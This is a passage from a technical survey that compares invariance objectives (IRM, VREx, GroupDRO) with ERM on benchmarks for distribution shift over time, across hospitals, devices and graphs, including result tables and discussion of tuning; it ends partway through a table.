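Wild-Time also includes incremental training, which updates the same model on each year's data in order, so the most recent data influence it last. Plain fine-tuning done this way scored 50.3% on arXiv titles, 4.4 points above ERM and more than 11 points above IRM and GroupDRO. On readmission, an incremental method that protects important weights from large changes scored 66.4%, compared with 61.3% for ERM.

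Favouring recent data does not always help, however. Fine-tuning scored 44.2% on the satellite images, about the same as IRM and GroupDRO, and 63.4 on hospital deaths, far below all three. When Yao and colleagues updated and tested the models year by year, the invariance methods won more comparisons than the incremental ones. Madaan and colleagues used the latest model as their baseline and found that, of the adjustments they tried, only shrinking its weights slightly towards zero consistently avoided making it worse.

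### Time series from different people and devices

Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, tested all three objectives on time series such as brain recordings and video. A time series is not necessarily split by time, though. In five of their seven real datasets, the environments are people, devices or laboratories, and the model has to cope with one it has not met before. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the estimated error in brackets:

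| Task | Environments | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | Recording machines | 62.8 (0.6) | 58.7 (1.3) | 48.6 (1.7) | 62.0 (0.8) |
| Sleep stages | Age groups | 67.3 (0.8) | 62.7 (0.7) | 56.1 (1.4) | 65.2 (0.8) |
| Imagined hand movements | Research groups | 64.3 (0.5) | 63.9 (0.2) | 63.2 (0.3) | 64.8 (0.3) |
| Words in sign language | Signers | 53.4 (2.0) | 45.0 (1.6) | 46.8 (2.9) | 46.3 (2.1) |
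| Physical activity | Phones and watches | 84.4 (0.6) | 82.9 (0.9) | 83.2 (0.5) | 84.2 (0.4) |
| Average | | 66.4 | 62.6 | 59.6 | 64.5 |

VREx's losses of 14 and 11 points on the sleep tasks are much larger than the noise, as are IRM's losses of more than 4 points on the age groups. A likely reason for VREx's losses is that the environments differ in difficulty. Even when trained on all the age groups, ERM classified 74% of the recordings correctly for people aged 20 to 40 but only 69% for those over 80. VREx penalises differences in risk, and that penalty can fall if the model gets worse at the easier recordings.

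Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tuned every method by the DomainBed procedure, and poor selection does not explain the ranking. When they chose configurations by accuracy in the test environment, the averages were 68.3% for ERM, 66.4% for GroupDRO, 63.2% for IRM and 60.6% for VREx. (On their synthetic data, this choice did decide whether IRM and VREx beat ERM.)

Only the other two real datasets use time to define the environments. One task is to forecast the next day's electricity demand in five Australian states from the previous seven days. The environments are the twelve months and public holidays. The other is to recognise emotions in conversation, where the environment depends on how a speaker's emotion has changed since their previous remark, for instance from neutral to angry. All the environments occur in training, so neither task tests generalisation to an unseen period. The score is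 the result in the worst environment, an error for electricity (lower is better) and an accuracy for emotions:

| Task | Basis for choosing the model | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Average | 397 (9) | – | 415 (10) | 409 (2) |
| Electricity | Worst environment | 404 (7) | – | 409 (4) | 424 (13) |
| Emotions | Average | 57.7 (1.9) | 55.9 (1.2) | 59.4 (1.4) | 56.1 (1.2) |
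| Emotions | Worst environment | 56.3 (2.8) | 58.9 (1.1) | 57.7 (3.1) | 58.8 (1.0) |

ERM had lower error than GroupDRO on electricity under both selection rules, even though these tasks should suit GroupDRO. On emotions, IRM and GroupDRO did worse than ERM under one rule and better under the other, by margins close to the estimated errors. VREx beat ERM by 1.4 to 1.7 points under both rules, which is also within the noise.

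### Hospital records across the years

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, reduced the noise by training 20 networks for each task and method. They used intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database also used for two of the Wild-Time tasks. Four hours after admission, the networks predicted death within a week, a long stay, the need for invasive ventilation, and sepsis. The environments were 2008–2010, 2011–2013 and 2014–2016, and the test patients came from 2017–2019.

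IRM and GroupDRO performed about as well as ERM. Some methods in the study were significantly better or worse than ERM on particular tasks, but Guo and colleagues judged all the differences to be small. This gives little support to the lead over ERM in predicting hospital deaths in Wild-Time. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because the Wild-Time models used only diagnosis and treatment codes, while the networks in this study also used prescriptions, laboratory results and bedside measurements.

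Tuning accounts for part of the tie, because validation tended to select penalties too small to affect training much. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried larger penalties, but performance did not improve. Their validation patients came from 2014–2016, the training period closest to the test. Reserving recent data for validation can itself hurt performance. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that models performed better around the time of training when the split left no lag between the training data and that time.

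Adding newer records helped more clearly than changing the objective. Extending ERM's training data from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUC for patients in 2017–2019 by up to 4.9 points on the scale used above. Guo and colleagues illustrated the sepsis results with a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. If the alarm threshold were a predicted risk of 10%, the model trained on 2008–2010 would miss five of the 11 and raise 32 false alarms, while the model trained on 2008–2016 would miss three and raise 29.

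Domain adaptation methods also learn from unlabelled records of the target period. Guo and colleagues found no clear benefit from this either. However, *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) found that several adaptation methods improved on the unadapted model, though some only minimally. Its training patients came from 2012–2021 and its target patients from later years.

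IRM has done better across hospitals than across years. On intensive-care records from different hospitals, *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM raised the AUC for predicting readmission from the plain baseline's 51.3 to 58.3, and the score for predicting diagnoses from 53.9 to 59.2. These gains are many times the standard deviations of about 0.2. However, the readmission baseline was barely better than chance, so it was easy to beat. Hospitals may also differ more sharply than successive periods at a single hospital, which would give IRM larger differences to learn from.

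### Ships, weather and forecasts

Kolesnikov (2023), in *Wild-Tab*, tested the three objectives on tables of numbers, where the task is to predict a ship's power consumption or the air temperature. Conditions change along with time in these data. The ships meet different wind speeds in the test, and the weather records come from different climates. The average errors on the shifted test data, in kilowatts for the ships and degrees Celsius for the weather, were:

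| Dataset | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated | 932 ± 16 | 934 ± 20 | 1,094 ± 99 | 934 ± 15 |
| Ship power, real | 1,576 ± 133 | 1,782 ± 168 | 1,628 ± 49 | 1,784 ± 63 |
| Air temperature | 1.741 ± 0.008 | 1.737 ± 0.016 | 1.739 ± 0.003 | 1.734 ± 0.016 |

All four methods perform nearly the same on the weather data. IRM and GroupDRO had errors about 13% higher than ERM's on the real ship data, and VREx's was 17% higher on the simulated ship data, but results varied too much between repetitions for these differences to mean much. Kolesnikov also used the DomainBed search, so extra tuning does not explain ERM's lower errors.

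IRM has done better in forecasting. In the FOIL experiments, it had lower errors than ERM on all three datasets described earlier. But the network used for that comparison had no correction for the most obvious form of drift, and RevIN's simple correction reduced the errors far more than IRM did.

### Malware that keeps its purpose

Android malware offers a better case for invariance over time, because its developers rewrite the code but often keep its purpose. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, give the example of Airpush, a malware family that pushes unwanted advertisements. The 2014 version used a timer to show a notification every 24 hours. After Android 8.0 restricted background activity, a later version used a different method to keep running. Both versions still fetched advertisements from a web address and displayed them through a background service. Hiddad, a different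 family, does much the same. A detector that relied on these shared behaviours could recognise new variants that one relying on specific code would miss.

TIF treats periods of time as environments, according to when each app was observed, and builds on IRMv1. Zheng and colleagues list several weaknesses of IRMv1, including unstable convergence, weak guidance for the representation and overfitting to spurious features. They therefore add two components:

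- Contrastive learning gives each class several reference points in the representation, because malware consists of many families that do not form a single cluster.
- Gradient alignment encourages examples of the same class from different periods to push the model's parameters in similar directions.

On ten years of apps, TIF slowed the detectors' decline and outperformed existing methods. Its advantage was greatest soon after deployment, perhaps because new malware families keep appearing. These results are evidence that some useful patterns in malware last for years, and that training can make a detector rely on them more. They are weaker evidence for IRMv1 itself, because Zheng and colleagues added so much to it.

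### Does pretraining change the comparison?

In *WOODS* (2022), Gagnon-Audet and colleagues noted that large pretrained models for time series did not yet exist, and left open whether such models would handle distribution shift better. Researchers have since tested pretrained models on two related kinds of data, health records and tables.

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* describes a widely used sepsis model, developed on data from 2013–2015, that performed worse than expected at a Michigan hospital system in 2018–2019 and raised many false alerts. The paper reports that pretraining networks on large numbers of unlabelled health records, then adapting them to clinical predictions, made the predictions more robust to changes in the data over time.

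For tables, the benefit of pretraining depends on the model. *TabDivER* (2026) compares pretrained models with XGBoost, a standard method that builds many small decision trees, on six industrial datasets split by time. XGBoost was 84.9% accurate. Among the pretrained models, TabPFN-v2 and TabDPT scored slightly lower, at 84.4% and 84.6%, while TabICL and LimiX-16M scored higher, at 86.0% and 86.7%. Retrieving similar past examples to guide a prediction can reduce accuracy on such data, because the relation between features and labels may have changed since. *TabDivER* proposes retrieving more diverse examples, which raised TabDPT to 85.9% but lowered LimiX-16M to 86.5%.

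These studies are more about the choice of model than the objective. The closest evidence on combining pretrained models with these objectives comes from the older benchmarks, where some networks were already pretrained on images or text. In Wild-Time, these include the networks for satellite images and arXiv titles, the datasets where IRM and GroupDRO trailed ERM by the most. The sign-language network in *WOODS* also used pretrained image features, and all three objectives trailed ERM by 6.6 to 8.4 points on that dataset.

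## Do the three objectives beat ERM on fixed graphs?

On fixed graphs, IRM, VREx and GroupDRO usually score within a point above or below ERM, but they do much worse on some molecular datasets. The broadest evidence comes from GOOD, the benchmark of Gui and colleagues. Six of its 11 datasets consist of separate graphs, such as molecules, and the task in the other five is to label each node of a network.

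### Two kinds of shift from one attribute

For each dataset, Gui and colleagues picked one or two attributes that should not determine the label, such as the size of a molecule or the publication year of a paper. They made 17 such choices and built three splits from each, for a total of 51. One split has covariate shift, one has concept shift, and one is random for comparison.

The covariate split sorts the examples by the attribute and gives the training, validation and test sets different values of it. When the examples are handwritten digits turned into graphs, the training set has five colours, and the validation and test sets each have one new colour. The concept split uses the same colours in every set but changes how they relate to the label. In training, each colour usually goes with one digit, while in the test set colour and digit are unrelated. The attributes of a real molecule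 or paper can't be changed, so for real data Gui and colleagues create the concept split by assigning examples to the sets with probabilities that depend on both the attribute and the label.

In a covariate split, each training environment has a different value of the attribute. In a concept split, the attribute predicts the label with slightly different reliability in each training environment. In the synthetic Motif dataset, for example, the irrelevant base graph matches the label 99%, 97% and 95% of the time in the three training environments. This four-point gap is just short of the five points that IRMv1 needed to beat chance on Coloured MNIST.

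Gui and colleagues compared ten methods, including ERM, the three objectives and four methods designed or adapted for graphs. They chose settings and checkpoints on validation data that also differed from the training data. On each dataset, all the methods used the same type of network, except that Mixup used a modified version. The network was a GCN for node-level tasks and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) for separate graphs, usually with an extra node that passes information across the whole graph.

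The shifts are often severe. Under covariate shift, ERM's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 28.6% on the coloured digits, and from 92.3% to 51.7% on Motif graphs larger than those in training. Its error in predicting a solubility measure doubled for molecules of unfamiliar size. Accuracy fell much less on the citation network split by year, from 72.7% to 71.1%.

### Many wins, small margins

ERM had the best average score on only one of the 34 splits with a shift. GroupDRO came first on eight, VREx on seven and IRM on three. A direct comparison with ERM, calculated from the published averages, is much less flattering to the objectives:

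| Method | Best of all methods | Better than ERM | Worse than ERM | Average difference from ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 8 | 22 | 12 | +0.1 |
| VREx | 7 | 21 | 10 | +0.1 |
| IRM | 3 | 13 | 19 | −0.1 |

The last column covers the 30 splits with scores out of 100. The other four measure errors in predicting solubility.

Some of the wins over ERM are very small, which a count of wins doesn't show. On the citation network split by number of links, VREx scored 63.00% on the concept-shift test and ERM scored 62.99%, a difference of about five papers out of 51,380. Five of GroupDRO's eight wins over ERM were by less than half a percentage point. IRM won on CBAS, a small synthetic network, by about one node in a test set of 140.

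There were eight or nine methods on each split, so if they were all equally good, each would rank first on about four of the 34 splits by chance. Each objective also had at least three settings to choose from, while ERM had no comparable setting to tune.

### The citation network split by year

This dataset, GOOD-Arxiv, is a network of computer science papers, and the task is to assign each paper to one of 40 subject areas. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

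| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.08 (0.23) | 67.32 (0.24) |
| IRM | 71.04 (0.16) | 67.41 (0.16) |
| VREx | 71.12 (0.24) | 67.37 (0.27) |
| GroupDRO | 71.15 (0.20) | 67.45 (0.15) |

The largest lead over ERM is GroupDRO's 0.13 points, or about 63 of the 48,094 test papers. It is counted as one of GroupDRO's eight wins, although it is smaller than every standard deviation in the table.

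The tie under covariate shift is weak evidence against the objectives, because ERM lost only 1.6 points there, so they had little to recover. Concept shift is a harder test, since ERM lost 7.4 points, and none of the objectives recovered more than 0.13 of them. But the concept split doesn't test forecasting, because papers from the same periods appear in both training and test, and only the mix of subjects within each period changes. Neither split therefore shows how well the objectives work when the features that indicate a paper's subject change a lot from one period to the next.

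The graph methods did not solve the problem either. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, had the best score under covariate shift (71.34%) but trailed ERM by 2.5 points under concept shift. EERM ran out of memory here too.

IRM's penalty may have been too weak to matter. Gui and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 on this dataset, far below those used on Coloured MNIST, and they used validation to select 0.1 for covariate shift and 1 for concept shift. The penalty may also have been too weak on the coloured digits under concept shift, the graph version of the problem IRM was designed for, where the largest weight tried was 1. IRM scored 42.8% there and ERM 42.9%. In all three tests the selected weight was below the largest one tried, so there is no sign that a stronger penalty would have helped, but the experiments don't rule it out.

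### Where the scores did move

A few of GOOD's concept-shift tests show larger differences. The scores are again in per cent, with AUC for the HIV data:

| Data and attribute | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, by length | 72.43 (0.48) | 77.47 (0.71) | 73.16 (0.47) | 71.86 (0.23) |
| Twitch gamers, by language | 57.32 (0.18) | 59.17 (0.85) | 57.37 (0.14) | 60.27 (0.62) |
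| HIV molecules, by size | 63.26 (2.47) | 59.90 (3.15) | 60.23 (1.70) | 61.37 (2.79) |

IRM's best result is on the sentence data. Each sentence is represented as a graph of its grammar, with words as nodes, and the model predicts whether the sentence is positive or negative. IRM leads by five points, which is several times the variation between runs. Its accuracy on in-distribution sentences was 82.9%, compared with 93.8% for ERM, a trade-off to expect from a model that has stopped using length as a clue. Validation also selected the largest available penalty weight, 10, in this test.

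In the Twitch network, nodes are gamers, edges are friendships, and the task is to predict who streams mature content. GroupDRO beat ERM by three points and IRM beat it by nearly two, and both margins exceed the noise. When the test gamers spoke languages absent from training, both methods instead scored 1.7 points below ERM, a gap smaller than the 3.2-point variation in ERM's own results between runs.

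These gains also depended on using shifted validation data to choose checkpoints. When checkpoints were chosen on in-distribution data, IRM scored 66.6% on the sentences, below ERM's 67.3%, and GroupDRO scored 47.4% on Twitch, below ERM's 48.6%.

All three objectives scored below ERM on the HIV molecules, by 1.9 to 3.4 points. The subgraph method DIR scored 72.6%, which shows that a better solution existed. But DIR had the lowest score when the same attribute defined a covariate shift.

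### The rankings after more tuning

GOOD's *Leaderboard* later repeated the tests on separate graphs with a wider range of settings. It selected each setting by its average over three runs and then tested it in ten. For HIV molecules split by scaffold, this nearly reversed the ranking:

| Method | Covariate shift, paper | Covariate shift, leaderboard | Concept shift, paper | Concept shift, leaderboard |
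|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.58 | 69.55 | 72.33 | 72.48 |
| IRM | 67.97 | 70.17 | 72.59 | 71.78 |
| VREx | 70.77 | 69.34 | 72.60 | 72.21 |
| GroupDRO | 70.64 | 68.15 | 73.64 | 71.48 |

Under covariate shift, VREx went from 1.2 points ahead of ERM to 0.2 behind, and IRM went from last to first. Under concept shift, GroupDRO fell from first to last. ERM's scores barely moved. The leaderboard's standard deviations for covariate shift are 2.4 to 3.5 points, so all of these rankings are weak evidence about which method is better.

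Across all the graph-level tests, GroupDRO's results changed the most between the paper and the leaderboard. It beat ERM on 13 of the 20 splits in the paper but on only three on the leaderboard. VREx went from 12 to nine, and IRM stayed at eight. GroupDRO's small apparent advantage in the paper disappeared with better tuning.

IRM still beat ERM on the sentences after the wider search, at 77.5% against 72.9%. Elsewhere, the wider search sometimes made IRM much worse. For solubility under covariate shift in molecular size, its error rose from 0.24 to 0.70, three times ERM's 0.23. On the HIV molecules under concept shift in size, GOOD gives no score for IRM because the model underfitted the data. The leaderboard has no node-level results, so it can't be used to recheck the results on the citation network or Twitch.

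### Molecules in many small environments

IRM and GroupDRO did worse on *DrugOOD* (2022), a benchmark built from a large public database of drug experiments. The task is to predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. The environments are assays (the individual experiments), scaffolds or molecular sizes, and the test molecules come from environments absent from training. These are the AUC scores in the main version of the data:

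| Environments | Number in training | Molecules in each, on average | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assays | 311 | 110 | 71.98 | 69.22 | 71.54 |
| Scaffolds | 6,881 | 3 | 69.54 | 64.94 | 66.67 |
| Sizes | 190 | 193 | 67.48 | 57.00 | 60.90 |

Most standard deviations are around half a point, so only GroupDRO's result on assays is close to a tie with ERM. IRM's penalty weights ranged from 1 to 1,000, a range of stronger penalties than in GOOD.

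GroupDRO and IRM did worse than ERM on familiar data as well as unfamiliar data. On in-distribution molecules in the size split, ERM scored 92.4, GroupDRO 80.0 and IRM 69.8. *DrugOOD* suggests that the two methods make the training data harder to fit, which is consistent with these scores, and that they need more examples per environment than drug data usually provide. A shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the size groups contain the most molecules on average and show the largest losses. More data did help, though, as IRM trailed ERM by only 0.7 points, down from 2.8, on a noisier set of assays with six times as many molecules.

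*DrugOOD* did not test VREx, but Qiu and colleagues report scores for it on six of the benchmark's tests. VREx scored 1.1 to 5.2 points below ERM on five of them, and its gap was also largest when the environments were defined by size.

How the methods compare can depend heavily on the set-up. Koh and colleagues used OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset of molecules tested in 128 assays, with scaffolds as environments. GroupDRO scored nearly 5 points below ERM, and IRM scored nearly 12 points below ERM. GOOD also includes a dataset with 128 assays and a covariate split by scaffold, but on that split all four methods scored between 16.9 and 17.0. The two splits differ, so the scores are not comparable, but the gaps between methods should be.

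Two things probably explain the difference. Gui and colleagues merged molecules with similar scaffolds into larger environments, which gives a steadier estimate of each environment's risk. They also ended up with an IRM penalty weight of only 0.1, which would keep IRM close to ERM regardless of the environments. The tie in GOOD may therefore show only that a weak penalty does little harm.

### Baselines in papers on rival methods

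Most of the scores from 2025 and 2026 come from papers that propose a competing method. The researchers clearly stand to gain if their new method beats the older ones, but they have no obvious reason to favour IRM over ERM or the reverse. The greater risk is that they tune or train all the older methods carelessly.

The GOOD baselines that Qiu and colleagues list for ERM, IRM and VREx are identical to those on the leaderboard, so they add no new evidence. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) also has the leaderboard's scores for the HIV molecules, but its scores for Motif are different. For Motif with covariate shift in graph size, it reports 46.6% for ERM, 54.5% for IRM and 55.9% for VREx, while the leaderboard has all three between 53% and 55%. IRM and VREx therefore lead ERM by about eight and nine points in the newer paper, mostly because its ERM score is lower.

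Other reruns agree better with the benchmark. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) repeated the solubility tests and also found that IRM failed under covariate shift in size, with an error of 0.58 against 0.23 for ERM. Both methods had an error of 0.12 on in-distribution molecules, so in-distribution validation would not have revealed the failure. VREx's error was about 2% lower than ERM's in this test, and it was also slightly lower in the GOOD paper and on the leaderboard. This is one of the few advantages that have appeared every time, but it is small compared with the variation between runs in GOOD.

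*CGRL* reports 16 comparisons of IRM and GroupDRO on node-level tests from GOOD, and the two methods' scores never differ by more than 2.4 points. The choice of network mattered far more in one test, on university web pages under covariate shift, where IRM's score rose from 13.8% with one network to 30.7% with another, and GroupDRO's rose from 14.3% to 31.8%. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) compares ERM and IRM on individual assays from OGB-MolPCBA, with groups of scaffolds as environments. Their ranking reversed between two of the assays, and the scores varied widely between runs.

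The citation network split by year also has a newer ERM baseline, from *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026). Under covariate shift, its ERM network reached only 44.8%, compared with 71.1% in GOOD (2022). The proposed method scored 70.4%, more than 25 points above the paper's own ERM baseline but slightly below GOOD's. The paper states that its ERM network had not converged within the 120 epochs allowed, and warns against reading much into the method's lead over it.

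## Do they beat ERM on graphs that change over time?

On graphs that change over time, IRM, VREx and GroupDRO mostly score about the same as ERM with the same network. Methods designed for such graphs usually score several points higher, and sometimes more than 30 points higher. These results are weaker evidence against the three objectives than they seem, because the experimenters probably gave them random environments, which contain no useful information.

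### From snapshots to a prediction

Most methods treat a dynamic graph as a series of snapshots, for example one network of co-authors per year. The usual task is to predict which links will exist in the next snapshot. (The Bitcoin snapshots on which EERM beat ERM share no nodes, so no node there has a history to learn from.)

DySAT, a standard network for this task, uses *attention*, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the items being averaged. For each node, it first combines the neighbours' features within each snapshot, then combines the node's own representations across snapshots. It scores a possible link by multiplying the two nodes' representations element by element and adding the products. For example, two authors with representations (1, 2) and (3, 0.5) get a score of 4. A higher score means a more likely link. The experimenters mix real links with an equal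 number of unlinked pairs and report the AUC.

A node's neighbourhood, its features and their relation to the label can all shift together. If a database researcher moves into data mining, for example, new co-authors change the neighbourhood, new abstracts change the features, and the old co-authors predict future ones less well. The shifts also compound, because the links that serve as labels one year are part of the input the next.

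Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Environment-Aware Dynamic Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of a model trained on café customers' summer purchases. It may predict that they will buy iced coffee in winter, because it has learned their summer preference for cold drinks and missed their stable taste for coffee.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalized Dynamic Graph Neural Network with Disentangled Intervention and Invariance Promotion*, assume that the relation between a node's full history and the label stays the same and only the histories change. This is formally covariate shift, but it can still be concept shift for a model that has kept only a part of the history whose relation to the label changes.

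### How DIDA separates stable from variable patterns

*Dynamic Graph Neural Networks Under Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift* (2022) introduced DIDA, the first method aimed at these shifts. In DIDA, each node attends to its neighbours in the current and all earlier snapshots at once, and the attention takes account of dates. In a case study of clothing sales, the model had to predict a day 17 purchase that included both T-shirts and trousers. It gave a weight of 21% to a sale of two T-shirts on day 14, but only 8% to a sale of two pairs of trousers on day 3.

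DIDA computes two sets of attention weights, so each node gets two summaries of its neighbourhood. One should contain the stable patterns and the other the variable ones. The data doesn't label which patterns are stable, so the model has to learn to separate them during training.

DIDA replaces a node's variable summary with one from another node or another date and leaves the stable summary unchanged. Exchanging summaries takes much less computation than exchanging the actual links and features, and adds less than 5% to the training time on the co-author data. *Invariant Graph Representations for Continuous-Time Dynamic Graphs Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that these exchanges can take a lot of computation when links have individual timestamps instead of belonging to snapshots, because DIDA needs a set of exchanges for every snapshot.

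The main part of the objective is

L + λ · Var(L₁, …, L_S)

where L is the loss when the model uses only the stable summaries, and L₁ to L_S are the losses after S different exchanges. This is VREx's variance penalty with exchanges in place of environments.

After an exchange, the score for a pair of nodes is

(score from the stable summaries) × σ(score from the variable summaries)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose that the stable score is 2 and that three exchanges give factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The combined scores are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2. If the link really does appear, the losses are about 0.15, 0.31 and 0.60, and their variance is 0.034. The variance falls to zero if the exchanges make no difference to the loss.

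However, the penalty misses shortcuts that end up in the stable summary, because an exchange never changes that summary and so these shortcuts don't add to the variance. I-DIDA, the extended version by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, partly addresses this. It sorts the variable summaries into clusters, treats each cluster as an environment, and also penalises the variance of the ordinary loss across clusters. This amounts to VREx with inferred environments, and it can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works better in some clusters than in others.

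### Inferred and evolving environments

EAGLE, by Yuan et al., assumes that several hidden environments influence each node, such as a person's ties to coworkers and to former classmates. Its neural network has one channel for each environment and divides the weight of every link among the channels. For each node, it then measures how much each channel's representation varies and treats the least variable channels as stable.

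The cut-off comes from splitting the variances into two sets with totals as close as possible. It equals the average variance minus half the difference between the totals. If four channels have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {6} have equal totals, so the cut-off is the average, 3. The first three channels count as stable and the fourth as variable.

This rule gives training a starting point, but a representation that varies little may not have a stable relation to the label. For example, the background in a set of photographs could be equally green every year and still be a shortcut.

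EAGLE also trains a generator to produce new examples of each environment at each date. It replaces the variable channels with observed or generated examples and penalises the variance of the resulting losses, as DIDA does. The generated examples can cover conditions missing from the training data, but the generator learns from that same data, so its examples may not cover conditions that differ sharply from past ones.

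*Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoGOOD, which extends EAGLE by letting the environments evolve. EvoGOOD describes them with one factor that stays fixed and another that depends on its own past values. A recurrent network predicts the second factor's next value. Training encourages the fixed factor to stay the same when the snapshots are shuffled, since their order should not affect it. EvoGOOD can then generate examples of a predicted future environment. Like methods such as DRAIN, it uses forecasting, but it forecasts the environment instead of the model's weights. It also uses the variance penalty.

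### Selecting links

The Invariant Link Selector, which Tieu and colleagues published in 2025, chooses among the links themselves by means of an information bottleneck. In general form, an information bottleneck selects the part S of a graph G that maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(S; G)

where I measures shared information and Y is the label. A link must tell the model enough about the label to justify the information it adds about the graph. With β = 0.1, a link that adds 0.3 bits about the label and 2 bits about the graph is worth keeping, because 0.3 − 0.2 is positive. One that adds only 0.1 bits about the label for the same 2 bits is not. As with GSAT on fixed graphs, a predictive shortcut can pass this test.

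DyCIL, introduced in *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), also selects links, keeping the highest-scoring 10% to 40% in each snapshot, depending on the dataset. It predicts from those links, infers a distribution of environments from the rest, and applies the variance penalty across samples from that distribution.

### Links of an unfamiliar kind

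Yuan and colleagues tested the three objectives on three real networks. The co-author network has 16 yearly snapshots, the network of Yelp reviews has 24 monthly ones, and the network of actions on an online course platform has 30 daily ones. They removed one kind of link from the training and validation data: papers on data mining, reviews of pizza restaurants, and one of five clusters of actions. The models then had to predict links in later snapshots, first without the missing kind and then with it. These are the AUC scores, with the standard deviation in brackets:

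| Test links | DySAT, ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO | DIDA | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors, familiar | 88.8 (0.2) | 88.0 (0.9) | 88.3 (0.3) | 88.8 (0.1) | 92.0 (0.1) | 92.5 (0.2) |
| Co-authors, unfamiliar added | 76.6 (0.2) | 75.4 (0.9) | 76.2 (0.8) | 76.3 (0.3) | 81.9 (0.4) | 84.4 (0.9) |
| Yelp, familiar | 78.9 (0.6) | 66.5 (10.8) | 79.0 (0.2) | 79.4 (0.4) | 78.2 (0.4) | 79.0 (0.3) |
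| Yelp, unfamiliar added | 66.1 (1.4) | 56.0 (16.1) | 66.4 (1.9) | 67.0 (0.6) | 75.9 (0.9) | 77.3 (0.7) |
| Course, familiar | 78.5 (0.4) | 80.0 (0.6) | 83.1 (0.3) | 85.2 (0.5) | 89.8 (0.8) | 92.4 (0.5) |
| Course, unfamiliar added | 66.6 (1.2) | 69.2 (1.4) | 70.2 (1.1) | 74.4 (1.6) | 78.6 (1.0) | 82.7 (0.7) |

On the co-author network, all three objectives score slightly below ERM when the unfamiliar links are present. On Yelp, VREx and GroupDRO beat ERM by less than a point. IRM trails ERM by 10 points, but its standard deviation is 16, which suggests that training failed in some runs. All three objectives beat ERM only on the course data, where IRM leads by 2.6 points, VREx by 3.6 and GroupDRO by 7.8.

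Most of the objectives' lead over ERM in the course result has little to do with the unfamiliar links. On familiar links, GroupDRO already leads ERM by 6.7 points, VREx by 4.6 and IRM by 1.5. The ERM baseline also looks weak, since a simple graph autoencoder that ignores time scored 79.2 on the same familiar links, slightly above DySAT's 78.5.

Among the specialised methods, EAGLE ties with DySAT on Yelp with familiar links and leads it by 11 points with the unfamiliar ones, as a more robust method should. On the course data, it leads by 14 points without the unfamiliar links and 16 with them, so most of that lead comes from better prediction in general. With the unfamiliar links, EvoGOOD scored 84.5 on the co-author data, 78.7 on Yelp and 82.9 on the course data, only 0.05 to 1.5 points above EAGLE.

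### Artificial shortcuts

The co-author data also come in a version with an artificial shortcut. For each snapshot, the experimenters sample pairs of nodes, some of which will have a link in the next snapshot. They then add node features that reveal which pairs are in the sample. The features therefore leak part of the answer. A parameter p̄ sets the average share of real future links in the sample. It is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 in training and 0.1 in the test, so a model that trusts the leak will do badly. The test AUC scores were:

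| p̄ in training | DySAT, ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO | DIDA | EAGLE | EvoGOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 70.2 (1.3) | 69.4 (0.1) | 70.4 (1.1) | 70.3 (1.2) | 85.2 (0.8) | 88.3 (0.6) | 93.1 (0.0) |
| 0.6 | 64.0 (0.2) | 64.0 (0.4) | 64.0 (0.2) | 64.1 (0.2) | 82.9 (0.2) | 87.3 (0.7) | 93.0 (0.1) |
| 0.8 | 62.2 (0.4) | 62.7 (0.3) | 62.2 (0.4) | 62.1 (0.4) | 72.6 (3.3) | 82.3 (0.8) | 93.0 (0.0) |

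The objectives should solve this kind of problem, but none of them beats ERM by more than half a point. With p̄ = 0.8, all four methods score 94 to 95 in training and about 62 in the test. EvoGOOD scores 93 on both, whatever the strength of the shortcut, so it seems to make almost no use of the added features.

In two other constructed tests, the model predicts the class of each node. In Temporal-Motif, small house-shaped patterns of links determine the class, while other patterns change over time. The three objectives were 1.7 to 4.4 points more accurate than DySAT with ERM. But GCRN, an older network that also uses ERM, was 3.3 to 3.5 points more accurate than DySAT, and DyCIL was 31 to 34 points more accurate. On synthetic graphs from Sun and colleagues, VREx and GroupDRO stayed within about two points of ERM, and IRM scored 1.5 to 7.7 points lower than ERM. DIDA did not clearly help there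 either, scoring 28.1% with the strongest shift, below DySAT's 30.9%.

### Shift over time alone

The experiment that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues ran on Aminer, a citation network, has no added features and no missing category. The models learn from 11 yearly snapshots and have to predict which of 20 venues published each new paper. These are the accuracies in per cent for the last three years:

| Test year | DySAT, ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO | DIDA | DyCIL |
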